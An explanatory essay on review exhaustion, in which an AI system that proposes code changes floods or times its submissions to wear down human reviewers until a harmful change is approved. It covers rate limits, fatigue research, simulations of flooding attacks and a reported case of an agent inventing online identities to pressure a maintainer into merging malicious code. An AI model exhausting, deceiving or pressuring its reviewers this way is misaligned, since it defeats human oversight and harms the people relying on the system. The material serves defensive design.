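# Rate limits, size caps, random audits and reviewer rotation as defenses against review exhaustion

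## How a flood of proposed changes can defeat human review

A review gate is a rule that no change to a system takes effect until a human approves it. Software teams have used such gates for decades, and many now rely on them to supervise AI systems that write code. But a person can read only so much in a day. When too many changes arrive, reviewers may still follow the rule by approving each one, but stop examining what they approve.

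Suppose a delivery company uses an AI system to plan its vans' routes, and lets the system propose edits to its own program. The system detects that it rounds distances the wrong way. It cannot correct the program directly, so it opens a pull request, which is a bundle of edits with a request to merge them into the shared copy of the code. The page shows the deleted lines, the new lines and a short note on the reason. An engineer reads it, perhaps runs some tests, and approves or rejects it. Here the AI system is the proposer, the pull request is one change and the engineer is the reviewer. Now suppose a second pull request, with the note "tidy up logging", also deletes the record of which routes the system altered overnight. This is a harmful change, meaning one the engineer would reject if she understood its effect. Her catch rate is the probability that she rejects a harmful change when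 she reviews it.

On GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, a developer usually reviews an AI agent's proposed changes alone. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study in which Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 pull requests by AI agents from May to July 2025. For 78.9% of them, a single developer did everything from reading to merging. Most small teams that received more than 30 such pull requests in the period also worked this way, leaving the extra work to one person.

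### Attack, overload and deception

In a review-exhaustion attack, a proposer submits changes in a way meant to use up reviewers' attention and get a harmful change approved. The proposer can exploit the number, size and timing of the changes. An engineer might receive sixty pull requests in a day when she can examine perhaps ten before her accuracy falls. This limit, which varies from person to person, is her reviewer capacity. Large changes also make harm harder to detect, since four harmful lines are harder to find among three thousand than among thirty. Timing matters because ten changes are easier to review when spread over a week than when submitted in the hour before a release.

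Contributors can also overload reviewers without intending to. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the backlog at Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb still thinks that most of the people involved had good intentions. Someone who tells a coding agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects means no harm, but the maintainers, who decide what to accept, have to read the result. The problem extends beyond DataFusion. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) summarizes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one pull request in four was low-quality or AI-generated. On the largest projects, burnout had become the maintainers'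 main worry about AI-assisted work.

AI agents that people use for their own work can also overload them with requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which the agent asks permission for one step after another and the user stops paying close attention to the requests.

A single deceptive change can get through review without a flood of other changes. A false description such as "tidy up logging" might fool even a rested engineer who had nothing else to read that day. Limiting the flow of changes would do little to prevent this, but better tests or a more suspicious reading might. Deception and high volume can also combine, because a false description is more likely to get past a reviewer who is skimming.

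To a reviewer, an attack and an honest flood of changes may look identical. A cap on volume limits both, so defense depends less on telling them apart. Honest floods are useful evidence of how load affects reviewers, but much weaker evidence of how a proposer would respond to a defense it wanted to get past.

### Prompt bombing at Uber

The clearest documented case of a person worn down into a harmful approval comes from login security. Many companies use two-factor authentication, in which someone enters a password and the account holder must then approve the login through a prompt on their phone. The account holder is therefore reviewing each login. Anyone who has stolen the password can trigger these prompts at will, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) that attackers can generate hundreds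 in a short time. The account holder may then approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or because they believe one of the requests must be genuine. Security staff call this prompt bombing, push bombing or MFA (multifactor authentication) fatigue.

Repeated approval requests helped an attacker break into the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web and then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor did not let the attacker in at first but eventually accepted one request. The attacker then used that account to reach several others, gained elevated permissions in tools such as Slack and G-Suite, and downloaded internal messages and some invoice information. Uber found no changes to its code.

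The security news site Dark Reading reported that the attacker also messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as technical support, and advised the contractor to accept the prompt. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the prompts alone would have been enough.

Repeated attempts favor an attacker even against someone who never tires. If a user refuses each false prompt with probability 0.95, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Fatigue raises that chance by making the user less likely to refuse as time goes on.

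Defenders have responded in two ways. The first is number matching, in which the login screen displays a number that the user must type into the phone to approve the login. A user who is not looking at the login screen does not know the number and cannot approve the login just by tapping, so sending more prompts gains the attacker little. CISA regards this as an interim measure, weaker than phishing-resistant login methods. The second is to limit the number of prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approval requests from AI agents, discusses rate limits, a rule of one pending request at a time and a lockout after denials. It concludes that such limits leave an attacker fewer chances, but that an imperfect human still decides each remaining request. In the arithmetic above, a limit of three prompts would cut the 64% to about 14%.

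The parallel with code review is imperfect. Every prompt in a prompt-bombing attack is the harmful request, and a refusal barely hinders the attacker. In a flood of pull requests, most of the changes may be good, and a rejected harmful one stays on record, where it can make the reviewer suspicious of the next. A code reviewer also has far more to go on than a contractor looking at a login prompt on a phone. But code review has no ready counterpart to the number on the login screen, so an approval doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the pull request or just clicked the button.

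### The OWASP threat entry

Security bodies have begun to list the same danger for AI agents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose lists of common vulnerabilities many software developers use. Its guide to threats from AI agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), includes an entry called "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", which covers attackers who send human overseers so many requests that they rush approvals and check less carefully. One of its three scenarios combines too many tasks, artificial time pressure and complicated decisions, which roughly correspond to number, timing and size. The other two, in which the attacker tampers with what the reviewer sees or slowly undermines the reviewer's trust in the system, involve deception more than exhaustion.

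OWASP recommends limiting the rate at which an AI system sends notifications and approval requests, putting the riskiest items first in the queue, and automatically approving low-risk items so that people can concentrate on the rest. It also recommends dynamically balancing work among reviewers, giving them short AI-written explanations, and, in high-risk work, flagging cases where someone denied a request and later approved it under suspicious conditions. Balancing work resembles reviewer rotation, but it is meant to even out the load rather than make the reviewer unpredictable. OWASP's playbook for this threat doesn't include size caps on requests or random second reviews, and it gives no figures for how well any of its measures would work.

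The ranking of the threat is also unsettled. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, lists "Scaling Human Oversight" among the new risks that agents bring, but the top-ten list in the same slides has no entry named for reviewer overload. The closest entry is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which users approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much.

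### Whether an AI system has done it

No public report of an AI system deliberately exhausting its reviewers has turned up, though one may exist. In the nearest real event, an agent tried to get past a reviewer through pressure and deception rather than a flood of changes. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises with AI agents. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognized that the code was malicious and refused. The agent was running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and it is uncertain how far it recognized that it was dealing with real people, according to an AISI passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's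 weblog.

So far, deliberately exhausting a reviewer with a flood of actions has been shown only in simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. A filter selects which actions need a human's approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. A very cautious filter sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, so 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews. The malicious action comes 45th, twenty past the limit, and slips through 40% of the time. If the filter sends only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs more of them. The attack starts to succeed only after the attacker adds about 100, and it reaches the same ceiling of roughly 80% by about 250.

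These percentages follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewers took part. *Approve What, Exactly?* also assumes its fatigue effect. In its central setting, attacks succeeded in 35% of simulated sessions when the system asked for approval of everything and in 62% when it asked for nothing, so under those assumptions a tired reviewer was still much better than none. Simulations of this kind cannot show how people's accuracy actually falls with load, which has to be measured in real reviewers.

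### What the defenses assume, and what to ask of them

A rate limit restricts how many changes a proposer may submit in a given period or have open at once. A size cap limits how large one change may be, in lines, files or scope. Random deep audits send a randomly chosen share of changes to a second review that is much slower and more intensive than the ordinary one. Reviewer rotation changes who reviews a proposer's work, on a schedule or at random, so that the proposer cannot count on getting the same tired reviewer. None of these four defenses specifically addresses the timing of submissions, although an hourly rate limit comes fairly close.

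These defenses all assume that every change goes through review. That assumption can fail without any attack, because overloaded people turn review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that approves every action automatically, where the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. OWASP's advice to automate low-risk approvals creates a smaller version of the same problem. It saves attention, but it also gives a proposer a reason to make its changes look low-risk, so the proposer's own label is a poor basis for exempting a change from review.

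These defenses also assume that the proposer cannot change the gate's settings. A limit of ten changes a day does not constrain a system that can raise the limit. This is a practical concern in software because a project's rules often sit in the same repository (the shared store of files) as the code they govern. DataFusion's maintainers, for example, introduced their limit on open pull requests through a pull request. If an AI system is allowed to propose edits to such rules, the gate depends on the reviewer it is meant to protect, unless changes to the settings need separate approval from someone outside the ordinary queue.

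Even if both assumptions hold, the proposer may be adaptive, meaning that it knows which defense is in force and changes its submissions in response. An adaptive proposer need not be malicious. A human contributor who learns that long pull requests wait for weeks will start to send short ones. An AI system can also adapt without a plan. Mitchell and colleagues point to a possible feedback loop in which training reinforces the results of degraded oversight. If a developer trains a system on reviewers' approvals, the changes that tired reviewers let through count as successes, and the system may drift toward producing more of them.

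Each defense should therefore be judged by how it changes the catch rate, how much it reduces throughput (the number of legitimate changes approved per day), and what it gives an adaptive proposer an incentive to do instead. Throughput matters because a gate that approved nothing would catch every harmful change but be useless to the van company. The proposer's incentives also matter, since a catch rate measured on one stream of changes may not hold once the proposer sends a different one.

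## How a reviewer's error rate changes with load

An engineer's catch rate falls over a day of reviewing changes to a routing system. She might reject four in five harmful changes in the morning but only one in five by evening. Her reviewer capacity is the point at which this decline begins. Her team can't determine her catch rate or her capacity from its records, because a harmful change she approved looks just like a good one until something goes wrong.

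A long queue can make a reviewer miss more harmful changes in three ways. She may read too many lines an hour in order to finish. Her attention may drop after many decisions in a row, even if she gives each change as long as before. She may also see so few harmful changes that she stops expecting one. Harmless filler makes all three problems worse. If a queue of 20 changes contains one harmful change and the proposer adds 180 good ones, the harmful share drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the reviewer has ten times as many changes to get through. The cause matters because extra reviewing hours would relieve haste and breaks might relieve fatigue, but neither would make harmful changes less rare.

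### Haste

The best evidence on how haste affects reviewers comes from code review. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write small programs and record how long each step took and which defects they found. Review speed affected the share of defects found even after the analysis accounted for programmers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or slower, programmers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

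At 200 lines an hour, an engineer with four hours for reviewing can read 800 lines. If 4,000 lines are waiting, she has to read 1,000 an hour or leave most of them unread.

Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, had earlier compared fast and slow reviews in similar course data. Among people writing in C, design reviews faster than 200 lines an hour found 48% of the defects and slower ones found 67%. For C++, the figures were about 50% and 57 to 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. For code reviews, the effect of speed was statistically significant in both languages. Each extra hour per thousand lines was associated with a rise of two to four percentage points in the share of defects found. Slowing from 200 to 100 lines an hour adds five hours per thousand lines, so by that estimate it would be associated with a gain of 10 to 20 points.

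Individual reviews varied widely, though. Paulk's model of code reviews, which also included program size, coding time and the programmer's ability, explained only about 8 to 10% of the variation. He found no speed at which reviews suddenly became effective, so 200 lines an hour is only a rule of thumb.

These results apply to a review gate better than the laboratory work on fatigue and rarity does, but the two settings still differ considerably. The programmers were checking their own small programs for honest mistakes, and they chose their own speed. An engineer reviewing an AI system's pull request has to work out what someone else's code is for, and the pull request's description may be false. She would probably need more time per line than the programmers in the course did.

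### Fatigue

Research on fatigue in monitoring tasks goes back to the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Later researchers found similar declines in other monitoring tasks and named the effect the vigilance decrement.

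*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments like Mackworth's appear briefly and vanish, whereas a radiologist's image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A pull request stays in view too, so an engineer whose attention lapses for ten seconds can reread the lines. Reading code is also more active than watching a dial. For both reasons, Mackworth's half hour is a poor guide to how many pull requests someone can review before tiring.

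Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. If so, the effects of fatigue and rarity partly overlap, since a dull run of harmless cases gives the mind more chance to wander.

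Mitchell and colleagues raise the related concern that routine decisions encourage people overseeing AI agents to judge quickly and by habit, and that people do not easily switch to slow, deliberate reasoning partway through a task. An engineer who has just approved thirty tidy-ups might therefore judge the thirty-first change the same way, even with plenty of time left. This argument comes from general psychology, and nobody seems to have tested it on a queue of pull requests.

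To limit fatigue, the software inspection rules Paulk cites from the 1970s and 1980s cap review meetings at two hours. But a manager can't use that cap to predict how well a reviewer will do on the fortieth review of the day. That would require measuring catch rates at different points in the queue. Turan proposes such a study for reviews of AI agents' actions and believes it would produce the first fatigue curve of its kind.

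### Rarity

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people miss rare things far more often than common ones. Their volunteers searched artificial images of baggage for forbidden objects. When the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this result as a reason for concern about cancer screening. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% or fewer of images, and radiologists' miss rates can reach 30%.

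The low-prevalence effect has been hard to remove. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list attempts that failed, including making people wait before they could answer. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, but they still did worse on rare targets. Results conflict on whether having two people search together helps. Forced waiting might also fail in code review, where holding every pull request open for ten minutes could delay an engineer's approval without making her look more carefully.

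Rarity is less certain to have the same effect on someone reading code. A baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, but a harmful change may not look distinctive, and the engineer finds it by understanding what the code does. She also rejects or sends back changes fairly often because of ordinary bugs, so saying no is not rare for her. That might keep her alert to harm in general, or it might train her to notice ordinary bugs and leave her no better at spotting a deleted audit record.

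### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

If fatigue lowers the catch rate, sending more changes to a person can make a system less safe. Turan's simulation shows how, using 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying a program to a test server. Turan deliberately chose many difficult cases and labeled 42 actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous.

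A filter, made up of fixed rules and a language model, then gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the simulated reviewer sees the rest. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more work. The reviewer's reliability, r, depends on how many actions have come up for review so far, l, and on the reviewer's capacity, C:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

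With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the 20% floor at the 65th review. A dangerous action can therefore take effect either because the filter never shows it to the reviewer or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it. Turan tried every threshold at three capacity levels to find the setting that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that took effect at that setting | Dangerous actions that took effect when the reviewer saw everything |
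|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the middle row, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions reviews the last 60 at the floor and, by the formula, has an average miss rate of about 52% over the whole queue. Turan's figure of 57% is a little higher because the dangerous actions came slightly later than average. If the filter sends only 80 actions, the reviewer is at the floor for only 15 of them, and the average miss rate on those 80 is about 36%. Some dangerous actions now run unreviewed, but the gain in the reviewer's accuracy more than makes up for it.

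This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve. If accuracy fell slowly enough with load, it would be safest for the reviewer to see everything. The formula also doesn't account for rest, time spent on each action or the rarity of dangerous actions. Rarity matters because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, whereas nearly all ordinary pull requests would be harmless. A good filter could therefore spare the reviewer much more work, but the reviewer might also stop expecting danger. Turan regards the simulated failure rates as lower bounds because real people make mistakes even when fresh.

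What counts as a miss is also somewhat uncertain. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may disagree by more or less than this, but a team has to decide what it would reject before it can measure its catch rate.

The formula also explains Turan's flooding result. The attacker must first use up the reviewer's 25 good reviews. That takes about 28 harmless actions against the strict filter, which sends most of them for review, and about 96 against the looser one, which sends only about a quarter.

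The looser filter automatically runs any action with a risk score below 35, while the strict filter's threshold is 10. This raises the risk that a harmful action runs without review, but this part of the simulation leaves that risk out because Turan assumed that the malicious action would always reach the reviewer. A real proposer facing the looser filter would have more to gain from making a harmful action look harmless, and less reason to flood the reviewer.

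### Review in open-source AI projects

Records of real reviewers show how much they comment, but not how much they miss. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors test whether developers understand their AI-assisted work. They collected pull requests from 2,135 open-source repositories run by 224 organizations with prominent AI projects, and compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Between the two periods, regular contributors' code output increased by a median of 183%.

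Where Bodkin and colleagues detected no use of AI, a second person had reviewed about 77% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. Where they did detect AI, the share was 71% in June 2026, but the gap disappeared when they gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. Review was much less common for what they call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, however, the June figure was 44%, so much of the apparent drop came from a change in which projects were in the sample. Bodkin and colleagues defined fleet operators by volume alone and did not establish how many of them used AI.

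A steady review rate can hide hurried reading, because a one-click approval counts as a review. Bodkin and colleagues therefore also counted reviewers' comments on particular lines. In early 2024 reviewers left almost 4 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 they left 1.8 where no AI use was detected and 1.4 where it was.

According to the monthly totals, that drop came more from larger pull requests than from fewer comments. Among reviewed pull requests with no detected AI use, the average size grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the average number of comments fell from roughly 1.5 to 1.1.

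This is what one would expect if reviewers were reading faster and less closely, but it doesn't prove that they missed more faults. The line counts include generated files and libraries copied from elsewhere, which few people would comment on anyway. Automated reviewers may have taken over the small remarks about style that people used to make, and Bodkin and colleagues did not count these automated remarks as human comments. Some of the code may also have been better. Bodkin and colleagues caution that such measures, whether they change or stay stable, don't prove how good or poor understanding is. But they cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted how many defects turned up after release, so thinner review is a reason to investigate.

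### Planted test changes

A team can estimate its catch rate by planting changes that reviewers should reject and measuring the share they do reject. It can't calculate this rate from comment counts because nobody knows how many harmful changes were in the queue. Someone outside the ordinary queue writes the planted changes, submits them in the usual way and makes sure they never take effect, even if a reviewer approves them. If the team spreads them over the day, it can also see whether the fortieth review is worse than the tenth.

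Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require at airports. It inserts a fake image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray picture of a traveler's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Supervisors also track each screener's results, and anyone who falls below the monthly standard has to take remedial training.

Planted cases may also help people find rare targets. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, a tenth of which contained a T. The students found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials, each containing a T and followed by feedback. In a later experiment with two different rare targets, planting cases raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%. Other results suggested that planting cases helped by making targets seem more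 common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

But the benefit was narrow. When students searched for both Ts and Os and all the planted cases contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. This suggests that if a software team planted only deleted logs, the engineer could get good at noticing deleted logs but remain as likely as before to miss a weakened password check. The measured catch rate would be misleading, because it would cover only the kinds of harm the team had thought to plant. It is also unclear whether planting is the best use of a second person's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not lead to more detections than having two people read each scan.

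The reviewing time that planted changes take up depends on their purpose. Measuring a catch rate takes fairly little of each day, but the results accumulate slowly. One planted change a day would use 4% of the engineer's daily capacity of 25 changes and give 20 results in a working month. If the engineer rejected 16 of those 20, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. After five months, 80 rejections out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%. Several reviewers could reach 100 results sooner by pooling theirs, but the pooled rate would hide differences between them.

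Offsetting the rarity of bad changes would take more than one planted change in 25. That is only 4%, and people in laboratories miss a great deal at rates that low. Becker and colleagues added one planted case for every five real ones. At that ratio, about four of the engineer's 25 good reviews each day would go to changes the company never meant to use, and someone would have to keep inventing convincing ones.

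Planted changes can also damage trust. An engineer who later learns that her colleagues were testing her may resent it, or start to suspect that every odd-looking pull request is a trick. Telling reviewers beforehand that some changes are planted, but not which ones, is fairer and might itself keep them alert. Managers also need to be careful with the results. Paulk warned that using programmers' quality data to decide promotions or raises could distort both the data and their behavior. An engineer whose pay depended on catching planted changes would have good reason to reject anything doubtful, which would delay legitimate work. Even without such pressure, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase.

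### A worked example

Since nobody has measured the curve for code review, any calculation about the defenses has to start from assumed numbers. Suppose that the van company's engineer catches 80% of harmful changes when she is fresh and has a capacity of 25 changes a day. After that her catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further change, down to a floor of 20%. For the change she reviews in position l that day:

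catch rate = max(0.20, 0.80 − 0.02 × max(0, l − 25))

The formula uses the slope and floor that Turan assumed. Its starting point of 80% is lower than Turan's because even a rested engineer makes mistakes, and Kemerer and Paulk's results suggest that 80% may still be too high. The formula treats all changes as equally demanding and assumes that the engineer recovers fully overnight.

| Changes reviewed that day | Chance that a harmful change passes if it comes last | Chance that it passes if its position is random |
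|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | 50% | 26% |
| 55 | 80% | 37% |
| 100 | 80% | 56% |

Beyond 55 changes, more filler doesn't raise the chance that a harmful change at the end of the queue is approved, because the engineer's accuracy is already at its floor. The chance keeps rising for a harmful change at a random position, since each addition increases the share of the day she spends exhausted. The gap between the two columns is widest at 55 changes, where coming last more than doubles the chance of approval. If the engineer reviews changes in order of arrival, a proposer therefore has a strong incentive to submit a harmful change late on a busy day.

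## Rate limits on how many changes may be submitted

A rate limit keeps proposers from sending a reviewer more changes than she can examine carefully. On the fatigue curve assumed for the van company's engineer, she does her best work on the first 25 changes of the day, so the company could hold the 26th until the next day. But limits that look alike can have very different effects on her workload.

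### What a limit can count

The simplest rate limit is a fixed maximum per period, such as 25 changes a day. Web services use these limits to protect their computers from automated requests. GitLab (2026), which hosts code for millions of projects, announced that from October 19 it would accept at most 60 requests an hour from each internet address if the user had not signed in, and many more from signed-in users. A daily limit controls a reviewer's total load, but all 25 changes could still arrive in the same hour.

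A ceiling on open changes instead limits how many of a proposer's changes can await a decision at once. Each approval or rejection frees a place. This keeps the queue short and slows submissions when reviewers slow down, so nobody has to estimate their capacity. But it doesn't limit how many changes a reviewer handles in a day, and it lets the proposer submit more when review becomes hasty. Suppose the van company's AI system may have five pull requests open. If the tired engineer starts approving them after a glance, the system can replace each one immediately and get a hundred approved by evening.

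A token bucket permits short bursts. Each change uses one token, and the bucket gains r tokens a day up to a maximum of B, so the proposer can submit at most B + rT changes in T days. This suits honest programmers, who often finish several related pieces of work together, but bursts tire reviewers. If a bucket gains 25 tokens a day and holds 50, a proposer can save up tokens and submit 50 changes at once. By the assumed formula, the engineer would then miss a harmful change in the last position 70% of the time. To keep every 24-hour period within 25 changes, B and r must add up to no more than 25, as with a bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains 15 a day.

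Any of these limits can apply to each account or to the whole queue. With only a per-account limit of 25 changes a day, ten accounts could still send 250. A limit on the whole queue can match the reviewers' capacity, but one busy submitter can then fill it. A team can combine the two by accepting 25 changes a day in total and no more than 10 from any account. Many systems also relax the limit for trusted submitters, which reduces waiting for reliable contributors and gives others a reason to earn trust.

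### Why a queue outgrows its reviewers

A review queue grows without limit as long as its arrival rate (the number of changes submitted per day) exceeds its service rate (the number reviewers can finish per day). If 40 changes arrive each day and reviewers finish 25, the backlog grows by 15 a day and reaches 300 after 20 working days. Reviewing the changes in a different order can't prevent this.

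A limit set exactly at review capacity leaves no slack for days with more submissions or slower reviews than average. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average number of days from submission to decision is 1 divided by the difference between daily review capacity and average daily submissions. If reviewers can handle 25 changes a day, a change takes a fifth of a working day on average when 20 arrive per day and a full working day when 24 do.

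Real queues rarely grow forever, because contributors give up or reviewers hurry. Hurrying makes capacity hard to infer from the records. If the engineer clicks through 100 changes in a day, her apparent service rate is 100, and a manager who based the limit on that figure would keep her exhausted. The limit has to follow her reviewer capacity instead, and change when that capacity does. A limit of 25 is too high in a week when she spends half her time on other work. If a second engineer with the same capacity joins her, and each change needs only one of them, the company could accept 50.

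A team can also reduce the number of submissions that reach its reviewers without setting a rate limit. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spend no time on a pull request until it passes all 200 of their automated tests, as Chiang (2026) notes in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. For security reports, which are harder to screen with tests, they stopped paying rewards in January 2026, after the share of reports to their reward program that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% from 2025 on. Both measures work well against careless submissions. They would do less against a proposer that wants a harmful change approved, since it doesn't need the reward and has a strong reason to make the change pass the tests.

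### Releasing work at the reviewer's pace

Letting a reviewer rest can increase the amount of work she finishes. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, proved this for a model of a human operator, such as someone supervising drones, whose speed depends on recent workload. The operator's state, x, is a number between 0 and 1 that rises during work and falls during rest:

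dx/dt = (b − x) / τ

Here b is 1 while the operator works and 0 otherwise, and τ sets how long past work continues to matter. The time a task takes, S(x), depends on the operator's state when the task begins. In an earlier experiment with human operators, this curve was U-shaped. People were slow both when they had little to do and when they had been busy for too long.

A controller decides when to give the operator the next waiting task. Savla and Frazzoli showed that above some maximum arrival rate, the queue grows without bound whatever the controller does. They also proved that the queue stays bounded at every rate up to that maximum if the controller releases a task only when the operator is free and x, the measure of the operator's recent workload, is at or below a fixed threshold. If overwork slows the operator steeply enough, this maximum is higher than the rate the operator could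 sustain by working nonstop.

An operator can finish more tasks by resting between them. As an invented example, suppose that S(x) = 10 + 40(x − 0.5)² minutes and τ is 60 minutes. An operator who never rests drifts toward x = 1, where each task takes 20 minutes, and so finishes three an hour. At the best threshold, about 0.69, each task takes about 11.4 minutes and the operator rests for about 4.5 minutes before the next, finishing nearly 3.8 tasks an hour.

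For a review gate, this supports sending changes to the engineer through the day rather than all 25 at nine in the morning. But the theorem is about speed, and it assumes that every finished task is finished correctly. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) models something slightly closer to a tiring reviewer, because the chance of completing a task in each time step depends on past workload. *Queueing Subject To Action-Dependent Server Performance* (Lin, Martins and La, 2020) designs schedules for such a system that keep the queue stable while bringing the share of time spent working close to its minimum. In these models, poor performance makes tasks take longer, so it shows up in the queue. But a harmful change that a tired engineer approves by mistake leaves the queue at least as quickly as a good one. A schedule that protects her accuracy might therefore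 need more rest than one that only keeps the queue stable.

### What happens to the excess

Once the limit is reached, a gate can hold further changes back until the reviewer has room. Savla and Frazzoli call this task release, as distinct from admission control, which turns some tasks away. Holding changes back loses nothing at first, but if proposers keep sending 40 a day, the backlog grows as before, out of the engineer's sight. Changes that wait for weeks also go stale as other people edit the same code, and the pile of unfinished work gives managers a reason to raise the limit.

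Refusing changes over the limit prevents a backlog from forming. GitLab, for example, rejects requests that exceed its limit and tells the sender how long to wait before trying again. Refusal also makes proposers decide which of their changes matter most, but a newcomer with one good correction may not come back. A team could instead hold a few days' worth of changes and refuse anything beyond that.

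A gate can also approve the excess by default, for example by letting a change take effect if nobody objects within two days, but this undoes the defense. Suppose 100 changes arrive, the engineer reviews 25 and the other 75 take effect automatically. A harmful change at a random position has a 75% chance of skipping review and a 25% chance of being reviewed by an engineer who misses it 20% of the time. Its total chance of taking effect is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 80%. If the engineer had reviewed all 100 and become exhausted, the chance would have been 56%. Default approval therefore rewards a proposer for submitting more changes than anyone can review, and a proposer that could choose the position could guarantee that a harmful change takes effect by placing it among the unreviewed 75.

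### Limits in use

In June 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers cap how many pull requests a user may have open in their repository at once. The cap applies only to users without write access, who cannot change the shared code directly. Someone who reaches it must close a pull request, or have one merged, before opening another. Maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list, which exempts them from the cap without giving them write access. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, pull requests opened by an AI agent count toward the limit of the user it works for.

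Drafts, which contributors mark as not yet ready for review, do not count toward the cap. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* reports that one developer saw this as a possible workaround, because drafts can still clutter the list. A GitHub employee replied that maintainers can filter drafts out, and that the company might reconsider if complaints grew. Filtering protects reviewers only if a draft must count toward the cap before anyone reviews it.

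In August GitHub extended the setting to whole organizations. Administrators can now set the limit centrally instead of configuring each repository, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*. This saves administrators work, but the limit still applies to each user, not to the total number of pull requests reviewers receive.

GitHub lets projects cap each user's open pull requests at any number from 1 to 1,000. The developers of GRASS, a program for analyzing maps and other geographic data, chose 20. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) explained that he wanted to prevent a single user from swamping the project without bothering existing collaborators too much. He exempted no one, partly so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account. A colleague suggested that a limit of two or three might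 make people think harder about what belonged in the program. A cap of 20 is a reasonable barrier against one runaway account, but nobody based it on how many changes GRASS's reviewers can examine, and ten users could together have 200 open.

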